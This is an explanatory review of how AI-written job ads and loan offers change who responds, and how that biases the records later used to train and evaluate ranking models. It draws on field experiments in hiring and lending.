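# How AI-written outreach changes the populations on which later models are evaluated

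## What is the loop, and what are its parts?

Organisations increasingly use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write outreach, meaning texts that invite people to apply or respond, such as job advertisements, recruiting messages and loan offers. Outreach influences who responds, and the organisation later uses records of those people to train, test and audit other models. If those models or records then influence the next round of outreach, the process forms a feedback loop. Most of the research is about hiring.

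Employers already use AI both to write to applicants and to sort them. SHRM, an American professional association for human resources, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for its *State of AI in HR Full Report*. Of these, 39% had AI in their HR function, most often in recruiting (27%). In a 2026 poll of 1,000 hiring managers for the vendor Resume Genius, 31% said they used AI to write job descriptions or ads and 35% to screen or rank applications, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. An estimate based on the wording of the ads is lower. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) put the share of LinkedIn vacancies with AI-modified text at 3–4%, and at 10–15% for certain roles at firms founded after 2015. That estimate is older than the polls and counts postings, whereas the polls count employers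 who use the tools at all.

### One vacancy, step by step

Suppose a parcel company needs forty people to sort packages on the night shift. Its hiring pipeline runs from the first text to the last record.

1. Outreach. A manager gives a language model the pay, the hours and the duties, plus some notes on earlier ads that worked, and posts the result.
2. Application. Six hundred people apply. They are the pool, meaning the people who actually enter the pipeline, as distinct from the tens of thousands nearby who could have.
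3. Scoring. A ranking model, which the company fitted to the records of past hires, estimates each applicant's chance of still being in the job after 90 days. Any model that scores, ranks or filters the people in the pool is a downstream model.
4. Selection. Recruiters interview people from the top of the list and hire forty.
5. Outcome. After 90 days, twenty-eight of the forty are still there.
6. Reuse. The company compares scores with outcomes to judge the ranker, and perhaps refits it on the new records. The manager also tells the language model what sort of person stayed, so that the next ad appeals to more of them.

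The evaluation set, the records on which the company tests its ranker, comes from step 6, and every earlier step has left people out of it. People who never saw the ad, or disliked it, left no record. Of the 600 applicants, 560 have a score but no 90-day outcome because nobody hired them, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Only 40 have both. The company could instead test on something it knows about all 600, such as whether a recruiter shortlisted them. But it would then be measuring whom recruiters like, and the test would still cover only people this ad brought in.

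The missing records are also hard to interpret. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, notes that people may not have applied because they never saw the job, did not want it, expected a rejection, or were not a good fit.

Some of this thinning is avoidable. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) uses data from a Mexican hiring platform whose clients want fewer new hires to leave within 90 days. The platform collects assessment answers and 90-day outcomes before a client starts screening with the assessment, and the study keeps these evaluation data separate from later, screened applications. The model's choices therefore don't affect the evaluation data, but the client's earlier ads and recruiters still do, since 90-day outcomes exist only for people who applied and were hired.

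Candidate sourcing runs in a different order. Hiring teams search profiles and decide whom to contact, so the ranker runs before any message goes out. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) presents a ranker for this task, trained without large logs of past behaviour on relevance labels from a language model. Such labels cut the link between past applicants and training, but Zhao and Wei warn that if one model family both generates and judges the examples, apparent gains may come from a shared style rather than better recruitment decisions.

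### How a pool can change

We write *x* for what the company records about an applicant, such as a test score and years of experience, and *y* for the outcome, which here is whether the person stays 90 days.

In a covariate shift, the mix of *x* changes but the link between *x* and *y* stays the same. For example, the manager adds "no experience needed" to the ad and more first-time workers apply, but those with a given test score stay as often as before. The ranker can still get worse. According to *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a sound credit-scoring model may lose accuracy simply because the new applicants fall in a region that the training data barely covered.

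In a concept shift, people with the same *x* have different outcomes on average than before. For example, if the company's ad warns about heavy parcels, recruits might arrive prepared and quit less often than equally experienced recruits did last year. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives medical examples of both shifts. A triage system may change which patients arrive but not the relation between symptoms and illness, which is a covariate shift. A high-risk prediction may prompt treatment that prevents the patient's readmission to hospital, which is a concept shift because it changes the relation between *x* and the outcome.

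Selection on unobservables means that a message attracts people who differ in ways the recorded features do not capture. For example, an ad that promises quick cash might draw people who want a stopgap until summer, which the application form doesn't reveal. Suppose that, among applicants with the same test score, 90% of those who want a lasting job stay, against 50% of those who want a stopgap. If the old ad drew equal numbers of each, 70% of people with that score would stay. If the new ad draws four people who want a stopgap for every one who wants a lasting job, the figure falls to 58% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%). No individual has become less reliable, but to a company that knows only the score, this looks exactly like a concept shift. Companies often know little more than that. On the Mexican platform, no version of the data includes applicants' work histories, and neither the platform's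 models nor the researchers' use gender, age or education.

*Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, contains a likely example from a later step in the pipeline. One of its experiments added a 30- to 40-minute AI-led interview to a regular hiring process, and only about a quarter of the invited applicants completed it. Those who did may have wanted the job more than those who didn't, which a résumé would not show.

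Four measures recur in tests of a ranker, and all of them depend on who is in the pool. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines them in terms that also apply to hiring. The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of the pool with the outcome being predicted, here the share who would stay. Precision is the share of people marked as promising by the model who actually stay. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen stayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen leaver, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of applicants with a score of 70% should stay.

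### What a randomised field experiment can establish

If a company rewrites its job ad in May and gets a different pool of applicants in June, it cannot tell whether the change came from the ad, the season or a rival's layoffs. A randomised field experiment assigns the versions at random under ordinary working conditions. The parcel company could randomly choose half its districts to run the new ad and keep the old ad in the rest. With enough districts, the two halves differ systematically only in the ad, so any difference in applications larger than chance would produce is due to the ad. The result is an average effect for that company, those districts and that season.

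Meta ran a large test of this kind on product advertising. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, randomly gave each of 34,849 US advertisers one of two AI models to suggest variations of their ads over ten weeks in 2024. Advertisers whose model was trained on past click data had click-through rates 6.7% higher than those of advertisers whose model was trained only to imitate a curated set of ads. The random assignment supports a causal claim about clicks, but the test doesn't show whether the same kinds of people clicked more often or different people clicked.

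An experiment's results depend heavily on the step at which it randomises. *Better Together* contains two experiments for this reason. In one, the candidate pool stays fixed and only the recruiter's information varies, so any gain comes from better choices among the same people. In the other, applicants must pass the AI interview, so the pool itself can change. Zhao and Wei describe a much larger experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, in which a recruitment firm randomised 67,056 eligible applications among a human interviewer, an AI interviewer and a choice of the two. The AI interviews led to more offers, more job starts and better short-term retention. But the firm randomised people after they had applied, so the experiment could not show who would have decided not to apply if the ad had announced an AI interviewer.

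An experiment on ads randomizes earlier, before people choose whether to apply, which creates a different problem. The applicants from the old ad and the new one are no longer alike, so a difference in their 90-day retention reflects both the kind of people each ad attracted and any effect the ad had on them, such as preparing them for heavy parcels. A trial at one company also cannot show what happens once its rivals adopt the same wording.

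### Five places where a decision can feed back

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish open from closed loops, using terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. In an open loop, inputs pass through the system and out, while in a closed loop the output returns as an input to some part of the system. They break automated decision-making into blocks: a process samples a person from the population, the person has real attributes, measurement turns these into recorded features and an outcome, a model makes a prediction, and a decision follows. The decision can affect five of these blocks, which gives five loops.

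| Loop | What the decision changes | At the parcel company |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the process next time | After many rejections in one neighbourhood, people there stop applying |
| Individual | The person's real attributes | Sorters whom the company hires become faster at the work |
| Feature | The recorded features, whatever happens to the person | A past rejection stays on file and lowers the applicant's next score |
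| ML model | Which records enter the training or test data | The company refits the ranker only on people it hired |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | Supervisors give low-scoring recruits the worst shifts, and they quit |

Outreach needs a small adjustment to fit this scheme, because Pagan and colleagues start from the final decision about a person and an ad comes before that decision. Choosing a text is also a decision, and it acts on the sampling block, so AI-written outreach belongs mainly with the sampling loop. Pagan and colleagues illustrate this loop with college admission. A group with low admission rates one year may feel discouraged from applying the next, and might eventually disappear from the candidate pool. An ad that the manager models on last year's successful hires could also reduce applications from such a group, even if the manager rejected no one.

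Once the company reuses the records, the sampling loop also becomes an ML model loop. Pagan and colleagues would call it only an open-loop system with memory if every person's features and outcome went into the data whatever the decision. Hiring doesn't meet that condition, because the ad affects who leaves any record and the hiring decision determines whose record includes an outcome. Pagan and colleagues note that when past decisions influence the test sample in this way, the evaluation can be biased along with the training.

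Their example from speech recognition shows why such a loop is hard for the company running the system to see. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Google Home have served native speakers better than non-native speakers. If the non-native speakers give up on the product, its maker receives and trains on recordings only from native speakers, and the product becomes even less accurate for the people who left. The average error rate among current users may fall, because the users with the most errors have gone. Pagan and colleagues present this as a possibility and give no measurements of users actually leaving. The parcel company would be in the same position if its ad put off older workers. It could find that the ranker treats older applicants well, yet have no record of the people who closed the page without applying.

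A simulation in the same paper shows how much a closed sampling loop can change a population. It starts with 1,000 users of an online platform, 496 in one group and 504 in the other, and the first group is on average more interested in a certain item. Users leave if the platform does not recommend the item to them. Each newcomer who replaces them belongs to a group with probability equal to that group's current share. After 10,000 steps the second group has shrunk to 89 users. Much of this decline comes from the replacement rule, which copies whatever mix the platform already has. An employer comes fairly close to that rule by describing last year's staff in every new brief, but not by writing each ad afresh.

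### One-way effects and closed loops

Steps 1 to 5 at the parcel company run in one direction, with the ad changing the pool and the pool changing whom the company hires and how well they do. Step 6 closes the loop because the changed pool alters the next ad or the next ranker. If the company kept the same ranker and wrote the next ad without consulting the records, there would be no loop, however much the first ad had changed the pool. The ranker's test scores could still change, because the company would be testing it on different people. Performative prediction, the theory of models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict, covers what happens as the rounds repeat.

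In some product advertising, responses to one text shape the next. Meta's researchers trained their AI ad writer on the past click rates of ads that people had written. At Alibaba, the AI learned from responses to its own texts. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, tested AI-written product titles online against human-written ones and used the AI titles that won more clicks to train the next writer. A writer trained on 50,000 such comparisons beat the human titles only 42.1% of the time, which the researchers attributed to noisy click data from titles with too few views. After they weighted the comparisons by size and reliability, the click-through rate rose 1.11% above that of the human titles. Here the AI's texts affect responses, which in turn affect its new texts, but nobody scores or selects the shoppers, so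 there is no downstream model like those used in hiring.

LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, which finds candidates for recruiters, may come closer. In SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks*, a company executive said that recruiters' feedback on those candidates would help the product learn each recruiter's preferences. Selections in one search would then affect the candidate pool in the next. This is the seller's description of the design, and it includes no measurement of the effect on who ends up in the pool.

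Hiring research has so far covered the links separately. The interview experiments start with people who have already applied. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) covers the letters that applicants send on the platform Freelancer, where an AI tool helped write 16.8% of cover letters after its launch. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that there is little empirical research on how hiring algorithms affect applicants, because most studies take the employer's perspective. The full loop in hiring, in which an AI-written ad changes the applicant pool and the changed pool then changes the ranker or the next ad, is an inference from these separate studies.

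## Does the wording of an invitation change who responds?

Most field experiments on the wording of job ads used human-written text. They test the first step of the loop, in which outreach affects who is in the applicant pool. The evidence is much better on how wording changes the number of applicants and their recorded features than on how it changes their hidden traits.

### Requirements and benefits

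According to a popular claim, men apply for a job when they meet 60% of the listed requirements, and women only when they meet all of them. The figures come from an internal Hewlett-Packard report that Sheryl Sandberg cited in her book *Lean In*. In *Job Credentials in the Labor Market*, the plan for a trial at Uber, Abraham (2018) pointed out that no rigorous economic study had confirmed them. If the claim were right, a shorter list of requirements should attract more women.

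Uber's careers website randomly showed each of about 60,000 visitors one of two versions of the ads for more than 600 corporate jobs. The trial ran from August to December 2018, according to Abraham's registration. Half the visitors saw the original ads, and the rest saw ads without optional requirements such as "PhD preferred" or adjectives such as "excellent" before "coding skills". The researchers also reworded vague demands such as "think like your enemy", and changed nothing outside the list of requirements.

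*Words matter* (Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein, 2024) reports that shorter lists of qualifications in Uber's job ads raised applications by 7%, with similar increases among men and women. The additional men came from all skill levels, including the top, but the additional women were less skilled, and some highly skilled women dropped out. The women in the pool were therefore less skilled on average, which Uber would have missed if it had tracked only the share of women.

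The trial probably understates these effects a little. Abraham expected some people to see both versions, for example on a phone and a laptop, or on LinkedIn first and Uber's own site later, which makes the two groups more alike. The sample covers only people who went directly to Uber's website. Someone who finds an Uber ad on a job board may know less about the company and respond differently.

The second trial tested the emphasis that job ads put on benefits. Fuchs, Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *How to Attract Talent?*, worked with the German unit of a large semiconductor company, which employs about 3,000 people in a rural area and has trouble finding engineers. Over twelve months they varied all 105 of its new ads for technical jobs, which drew 1,583 applications. Each ad ran in three versions for ten days each, in random order. One version added a sentence about flexibility and fitting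 the job around private life, another added a sentence about personal and salary growth, and the third added neither. All three already mentioned flexible hours and career opportunities in a long list of benefits at the bottom, so the extra sentence changed the emphasis and added almost no information.

Neither the flexibility sentence nor the career sentence had a statistically significant effect on the number of applications across all the ads, and the 73 ads for experienced staff showed no effect. In the 32 ads for entry-level jobs, the flexibility sentence raised applications by about 44% and the career sentence by about 35%. Applications from women rose by 82% with the flexibility sentence but did not rise with the career sentence, while applications from men rose by around 40% with either.

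The career sentence also attracted stronger candidates. Applications from graduates of Germany's leading universities nearly doubled, from about one every seventeen days to one every nine. The number of applicants whom managers considered a good fit rose by 56%, and interview invitations rose by 79%. These increases are based on small counts from only 32 ads, and several fall just inside or just outside the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, depending on the method. It is perhaps safer to conclude that the quality of applicants did not decline.

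A parallel survey helps to explain the response. Fuchs and colleagues showed 2,014 students in technical subjects one of the three versions of the ad and asked what they expected of the job. The flexibility sentence raised expectations of flexibility by about 0.12 standard deviations. The career sentence raised career expectations by 0.14 and lowered expectations of flexibility by about 0.11, although the ad offered no less flexibility. The students apparently inferred that a firm that stresses growth wants long hours. A true and seemingly attractive sentence can therefore put off some readers.

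### Gendered words

Other studies change the tone of a job posting but keep the job's requirements and benefits the same. Psychologists have compiled lists of words with masculine associations, such as "competitive" and "assertive", and feminine ones, such as "supportive" and "compassionate". The early evidence that such words matter came from laboratory experiments with invented job postings. In *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process*, a commentary on later research, Cheryan and Muragishi (2025) noted that such results do not always hold up in less controlled settings.

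Joyce He and Sonia Kang persuaded a Canadian investment firm to edit a real ad for an entry-level job that mostly men applied for. The firm reposted the job about once a month. In January 2019 it replaced masculine words with neutral ones, for example changing "passion for capital markets" to "interest in capital markets", and its HR team checked that the content stayed the same. Masculine words fell from 1.52% of the text to 0.6%. Kang and He report in *A fair hiring hack* that the proportion of women among applicants rose immediately by "approximately four per cent" and stayed higher for the next ten months.

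Kang and He's summary doesn't make clear whether women's share of applicants rose by four per cent or four percentage points. Women made up 19% of the 3,503 applicants over the whole period, so four points would be a rise of about a fifth, while four per cent would be a rise of less than one point. The comparison is also before-and-after, without random assignment, so anything else that changed in early 2019 could have contributed to the rise.

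The pattern among men makes the researchers' explanation more plausible. UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads*, a brief on an earlier draft, reports that the number of male applicants rose too, and that the increase came from men with less typically male first names. In He and Kang's survey data, men with such names identify less strongly with being male. This pattern is harder to explain by a general change in the job market. He and Kang also ran a randomised survey in which 790 people rated the old or the new ad under a fictional company name. Strongly identified women and weakly identified men found the neutral version more appealing, while other women and men rated the two about the same. But these people were only rating an ad, not deciding whether to spend time applying.

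Emilio Castilla and Hye Jin Rho reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*. They first analyzed two years of data from an online recruiting platform, covering 296,000 US postings and 487,000 job seekers. They scored how feminine each posting's wording was and looked at who sent the recruiter an inquiry. A posting one standard deviation more feminine was associated with a 0.3% increase in the probability that a woman rather than a man inquired, according to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women*. The effect is statistically significant because the sample is so large, but it is too small for an employer to notice.

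Castilla and Rho then ran an experiment with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 1,500 people asked to learn more about a part-time job as a research assistant, and each saw a feminine, masculine or neutral description at random, with a male, female or unnamed recruiter. Neither the wording nor the recruiter had a statistically significant effect on women's probability of applying. This is weaker evidence than the platform data because each wording reached only about 500 people. If half were women, chance alone could produce a gap of up to nine percentage points between women's application rates under two wordings, so a modest effect might have gone undetected.

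Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026) tested a still smaller change in *The Gender of Opportunity*. German job titles have a grammatical gender. *Entwickler*, meaning developer, is masculine but traditionally covers everyone, while *Entwickler:in* adds a colon and two letters to include women explicitly. A job platform randomly assigned each of 1,898 ads one form or the other for the copies it placed on partner websites. The trial ran from September 2021 to November 2022 and covered three fields.

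The new titles had no effect across all the ads combined. In business and management, women sent about 2.4 more applications per ad, on a base of 4.9, an increase of nearly 50%. The researchers found no effect in marketing and sales, or in IT as a whole. Within IT, companies from other industries received about 1.9 more applications from women, but IT companies did not. Men applied as often as before in every field, although 178 people with hiring experience in a companion study had expected the new titles to discourage men from applying.

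Gorny and colleagues explain the pattern by what women already believe about an employer. In fields where women expect a male culture, three characters cannot change their minds, and in fields where they already expect to be welcome, they learn nothing new from the characters. Business and management, where women hold 44% of jobs, lies between the two. The explanation fits the results, but the researchers had not predicted which fields would respond, and the business effect is only just significant at the 5% level. The result needs to be replicated before an employer relies on it.

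### Why the results differ

Kuhn and Shen, in *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?* (2021), studied a Chinese job board that removed employers' explicit requests for men or for women overnight. Many more people applied for jobs that had previously asked for the other gender. Women's share of call-backs for jobs that had requested men rose by 63%, and men's share for jobs that had requested women rose by 146%. These requests were part of the ads' substance rather than their tone, and removing them had a far larger effect than any change of adjectives.

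Hu, Denier and colleagues, in *Language in job advertisements*, compared the wording of 28.6 million UK ads with the make-up of the workforce in 189 groups of occupations and industries. Family-friendly content, such as parental leave and flexible work, was associated with a higher share of women. Feminine personality words, such as "caring" and "attentive", were associated with a lower share. To try to separate cause from effect, the researchers used ad length as an instrument, a variable that should affect the workforce only through the wording. That is a strong assumption, because longer ads may also come from different kinds of employers. Still, the finding on personality words conflicts with the advice to make ads sound more feminine.

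But substance does not explain everything. The German semiconductor company changed no facts about its jobs and still got many more entry-level applicants, and a colon adds almost no substance. A better explanation is that a text changes behaviour when it changes what readers believe about something they care about. Experienced engineers probably knew what the semiconductor company was like, so they learned little from one more sentence, whereas new graduates knew less about it. Readers may learn almost nothing about a part-time research job on Mechanical Turk from seeing "supportive" in place of "assertive".

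The researchers also measured responses at different steps. Castilla and Rho's job seekers saw the wording only after opening the posting. Gorny and colleagues changed titles, which people see in search results and email alerts before opening an ad, and women's clicks on business ads rose by about 40%. A cue in the title can bring someone to an ad they would otherwise have scrolled past. Once they are reading the full description, they also have the pay, duties and location to consider.

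Rarity probably matters as well. Gorny and colleagues admitted only jobs that the employer had not already advertised with a gender-fair title, so the form still set an ad apart from many others. The form also carried information about the employer's attitude. When people with hiring experience chose titles for a test ad, their own support for gender equality influenced the choice more than their beliefs about what would attract applicants. If a language model added the gender-fair colon by default, the title would no longer depend on the employer's attitude. On a Spanish-language job platform where Del Carpio and Fujiwara tested gender-neutral ads, the average effect was zero and the ads affected responses to one another.

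Wording can matter even within one language. In *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*, Hetjens and Hartmann (2024) found that different gender-sensitive forms in German job titles correlated differently with the proportion of women viewing the ad. Their data come from ordinary use of the job site StepStone, without random assignment, so employers who choose a given form may also differ in other ways.

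### Traits that the records do not show

In the trials above, researchers judged the new applicants mostly by recorded information, such as degrees, managers' ratings or a platform's fit score. Gorny and colleagues found no change in the fit score, which a machine-learning model computes from the job requirements met and the application materials. This suggests that recorded quality did not fall, but the applicants may still have changed in ways that were not recorded, such as more of them wanting only a stopgap job.

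To detect hidden differences between respondents, a researcher has to follow them until an outcome is known, then separate the effect of who responded from the effects of the message and later treatment. Karlan and Zinman (2009) show one way to do this in *Observing Unobservables*. In their experiment, a South African lender mailed loan offers to about 58,000 former clients, each advertising a randomly chosen interest rate. After a client accepted, the lender revealed the rate they would actually pay, which was randomly set to either the advertised rate or a lower one.

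The two draws create three groups of borrowers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 18% default among those who accepted a high rate and paid it, 15% among those who accepted a high rate but received a low one, and 14% among those who accepted a low rate and paid it. The first two groups responded to the same letter, so they are the same kind of people on average, and the three-point difference between them comes from the terms of the loan. The last two groups paid the same rate but responded to different letters, so the one-point difference between them comes from who accepted. Since the researchers knew everything the lender knew about each client, they could attribute that difference to traits hidden from the lender.

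A third randomisation gave some borrowers a surprise offer of cheaper future loans if they kept up their payments. This gave them more reason to repay without changing what they owed on the current loan. Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence of moral hazard, meaning that borrowers' efforts to repay depended on the terms, and estimated very roughly that it accounted for 13% to 21% of defaults. They found weaker evidence that a higher advertised rate drew in people with hidden risks.

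One reason may be that the lender already knew these people. It had a good repayment history for each of them, and according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, it also took account of their earlier risk class when it drew the rates. A lender that writes to strangers knows much less about them, so more of their risk could be hidden. J-PAL's *Identifying Information Asymmetries in a Consumer Credit Market in South Africa* gives default rates of about 30% for the lender's first-time borrowers and 15% for repeat borrowers. Employers recruiting from the open market are more like a lender with first-time borrowers. An interest rate is also part of the offer itself rather than its wording, so the experiment does not show whether a change of wording would select for hidden risk.

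In another South African loan mailing, described in *What's Advertising Content Worth?*, Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues separately randomised the letter's content, the interest rate and the deadline. People who answered different letters therefore faced the same interest rates on average. Any difference in their later repayment would come from the letter, either because it drew different people or because it had some lasting effect on them.

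In the researchers' main results, some features of the letter had large effects on demand, including showing fewer example loans and not suggesting a particular use for the money. The researchers had found it hard to predict which features would matter. J-PAL reported that extending the deadline from two weeks to six also raised demand a great deal. A lender can't tell from an increase in demand whether the additional borrowers are better or worse risks.

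Some hiring trials come close to this standard. At Uber, recruiters could not easily tell which version of an ad an applicant had seen, so they had little chance to treat the two groups differently, and differences in how far applicants got would reflect the applicants. An experiment in Malawi without that protection is harder to interpret. In *Distorted Signals and Evaluator Bias*, Fleischman and Saxena (2025) advertised jobs in some areas with messages aimed at women. The women who applied there had the same measured skills as women who applied elsewhere, yet the firm hired fewer women. Either recruiters judged them differently or they differed in something the skill measures missed, and hiring rates alone cannot show which.

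Other researchers have followed recruits into the job. Fuchs and colleagues cite Delfino (2024) on how ads affect the later work of new hires, and Del Carpio and Guadalupe (2022), who found a case where a message that reduced gender stereotypes worsened the selection of workers. Fuchs and colleagues observed too few hires in their own trial to conclude much. Of the people the company hired, 47% had applied under the career version, against 26.5% under each of the others. An April 2025 draft of the paper says they could not rule out that applicants who saw the extra sentences wanted slightly higher wages and more flexibility. These preferences would not appear on a CV, but they might considerably affect how long people stay.

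The parcel company could adapt the lender's design. It would warn about heavy parcels in its ads in half its districts, chosen at random. In the other districts, the ads would omit the warning, but a random half of the recruits would hear it after accepting the job. All recruits would get the same pay, training and shifts. Recruits who read the warning in the ad and recruits who heard it later would have the same information, so a gap in their retention would reflect a difference in who the ads attracted, provided that few people withdrew on hearing the late warning.

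In the earlier stopgap example, changing the ad lowered retention from 70% to 58% among people with the same test score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, the company would need roughly 250 hires from each ad. At forty hires a round, that would take more than twelve rounds, and the job market and the company would also change over that time.

### How far the effects travel

It is well established that the content of an ad can change the number of applicants, and random assignment at Uber and at the German company leaves little doubt about the cause. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 44% increase at the German company amounts to about five more applications per ad over thirty days, at a firm that normally receives about twelve per job. The parcel company, with 600 applicants, should not expect the same percentage increase, or about 260 more applicants, from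 adding a sentence about flexibility.

Wording can also change the mix of people who respond, but the direction is hard to predict. Uber removed requirements in the hope of attracting more women and instead changed which women and men applied. The German company wanted more applicants, and in the April 2025 draft, Fuchs and colleagues reported that the additional ones all lived outside the company's federal state, though nobody had written the sentences with geography in mind. A ranking model that the company had fitted to mostly local applicants would then have to rank many people with unfamiliar schools, former employers and commuting plans.

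Gender-neutral wording has the least dependable effect. It helped in business jobs on one German platform and perhaps at one Canadian investment firm, but it had almost no effect across hundreds of thousands of American postings. If an employer changes only the tone, the gender mix will probably change little, with occasional exceptions in jobs where applicants are unsure what to expect. Cheryan and Muragishi add that if the workplace stays as masculine as before, some employees may see the new wording as hypocritical. If those employees then leave sooner, the ad will have changed the outcomes in the company's records as well as the applicant pool.

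The lending experiment establishes a method for testing selection on hidden traits, but gives only weak evidence of such selection, among clients the lender already knew well. Whether wording alone selects for hidden traits in hiring probably depends on how much the application form leaves out. The risk is greater for a company that records little besides a test score than for one that also asks applicants how long they plan to stay, though applicants who want the job may not answer truthfully.

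## What changes when AI writes the invitation or is named in it?

The trials described so far changed the text of ads that employers had already decided to post. A language model also makes ads quicker to write, so it can affect which ads exist. If a message mentions AI, for example because software will assess the applicants, some readers may respond to the mention alone.

### First drafts for first-time employers

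The main evidence on AI-written job ads comes from a field experiment on a large online labour market, where employers hire people for remote work such as programming or copy-editing. In the newest version of their study, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), Wiles and Horton report that employers with access to an AI-written first draft were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of hires did not rise. The first version, *More, but Worse* (2024), gave similar figures of 20% and 40% and describes the experiment in more detail.

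Between 7 June and 20 July 2023, the platform randomly divided 181,962 newly registered employers into two groups as they began their first post. One group wrote their own job descriptions as usual. The other group could choose to describe the job in a sentence or two and have AI write a full draft for them to edit. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*.

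One employer asked for an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in certain business media. The resulting draft listed strong knowledge of Excel as a requirement. It also listed research skills, attention to detail and time management, which would suit almost any office job.

About 75% of employers who were offered an AI draft opted for one, and most of them published it unedited. The platform also generated a hidden AI draft for each post in the group that wasn't offered one, so Wiles and Horton could measure how much of the AI's text ended up in the published posts. They used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which is 0 for texts with nothing in common and 1 for identical texts. Posts by employers who used the AI scored 0.89 against the AI draft, compared with about 0.3 for posts that employers wrote themselves.

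The 2024 draft gives these results:

| Measure | Without the AI option | With the AI option |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who published a job | 24.8% | 30.4% |
| Minutes spent writing | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Median length in words | 56 | 88 |
| Applications per post | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Applications that the platform recommended | 29.6% | 30.5% |
| Interviews per post | 1.60 | 1.35 |
| Posts that led to a hire within 14 days | 19.2% | 15.7% |
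| All employers who made a hire within 14 days | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The fall in hires per post, which is 18% in this draft and 15% in the newest version, can't be attributed to the wording alone. Random assignment made the two groups of employers alike, but the AI option influenced which of them posted, so the two sets of posts describe different jobs. The same caution applies to every other per-post figure in the table. The rows for publishing and for hires among all employers are safer because they compare the whole groups.

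The posts became more alike. Average length hardly changed, but short posts got longer and long ones got shorter. Wiles and Horton also converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured how close it was to all the others. Average similarity rose from 0.753 to 0.767, which is about a tenth of the range of the posts' averages (0.67 to 0.81). An embedding can reflect shared style as well as shared content, so greater similarity doesn't prove that the posts contained less information.

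Applicant pools also overlapped more. Across pairs of posts, the average share of one post's applications that came from people who had also applied to the other rose by about 9%. Wiles and Horton caution that this might only reflect the larger number of applications.

The AI also proposed the skills and chose the category for a job post, though employers could change both. Workers on this platform search by skill and can get email alerts by category, so the AI may have influenced who saw a post as well as how it read. Design and software posts listed about 0.3 more skills than before, from a base of nearly five, while administrative posts listed about 0.4 fewer.

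Employers outside the main English-speaking countries gained the most applicants. Without AI they received about three fewer applications per post than employers in those countries, and the AI option roughly halved the gap. But workers accepted about 63% of these employers' offers, compared with 69% without the AI option. Perhaps the fluent posts led applicants to expect a different sort of employer than they encountered, though the experiment did not test this.

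### Cheap drafts and vague ads

Wiles and Horton explain the missing hires with a model of an employer who decides whether to post a job and how carefully to write the post. They place each job and each applicant at a point on a line that represents kinds of skill. An applicant suits a job if the distance between them is less than *m*.

A carefully written ad attracts *N* applicants spread evenly within a distance *γ* on either side of the job. A vague ad attracts the same number from a wider range, *ργ*, where *ρ* is greater than 1. The probability that at least one applicant suits the job is therefore

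- 1 − (1 − *m*/*γ*)^*N* for a careful ad, and
- 1 − (1 − *m*/(*ργ*))^*N* for a vague one.

An employer hires only if there is a suitable applicant and the job seems worth its wage and the trouble of hiring. Employers who value the job little do not post it. Those who value it more post a vague ad, and only those who value it highly think a specific ad is worth the effort.

AI drafting makes job ads easier to post, so employers who care less about filling the job now post too, and they are less likely to hire. It also makes a careless ad somewhat more precise, though still less precise than a careful one. Some employers who would have written a careful ad now settle for the AI draft.

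Suppose, with invented numbers, that each ad draws 16 applicants. Each applicant has a 5% chance of suiting the job if the ad is careful, 2.5% if it is vague and 3.3% if AI wrote it. The chance of getting at least one suitable applicant is then 56% for the careful ad, 33% for the vague one and 42% for the AI draft. Using AI improves the chance of hiring for an employer who would have written a vague ad and lowers it for one who would have written a careful ad, though the latter may still prefer the AI draft because it saves time.

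The model allows total hires to rise or fall, so the flat total in the experiment is consistent with the model but doesn't test it. The evidence for the separate mechanisms is more useful. Employers with the AI option invited, shortlisted and interviewed fewer people per post, as one would expect if more of them were only half serious about hiring. Wiles told MIT Sloan that some had no real interest in hiring and wanted to see who was available. The posts were also more alike, which is consistent with less careful writing.

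The two versions of the study differ on how much each mechanism matters. The 2024 draft stressed that AI also reduced hiring for jobs that employers would have posted anyway. According to the newer abstract in Wiles's list of *Works in Progress*, most of the missing matches came from less serious employers, and at most a fifth came from more generic, less informative posts.

In the 2024 figures, out of every 1,000 employers without the AI option, 248 posted a job and about 48 hired someone. With the option, 304 posted and about 48 hired. If the 56 extra posts had led to hires at the usual rate, there would have been about 11 more hires. Generic text would account for at most two of those 11 missing hires.

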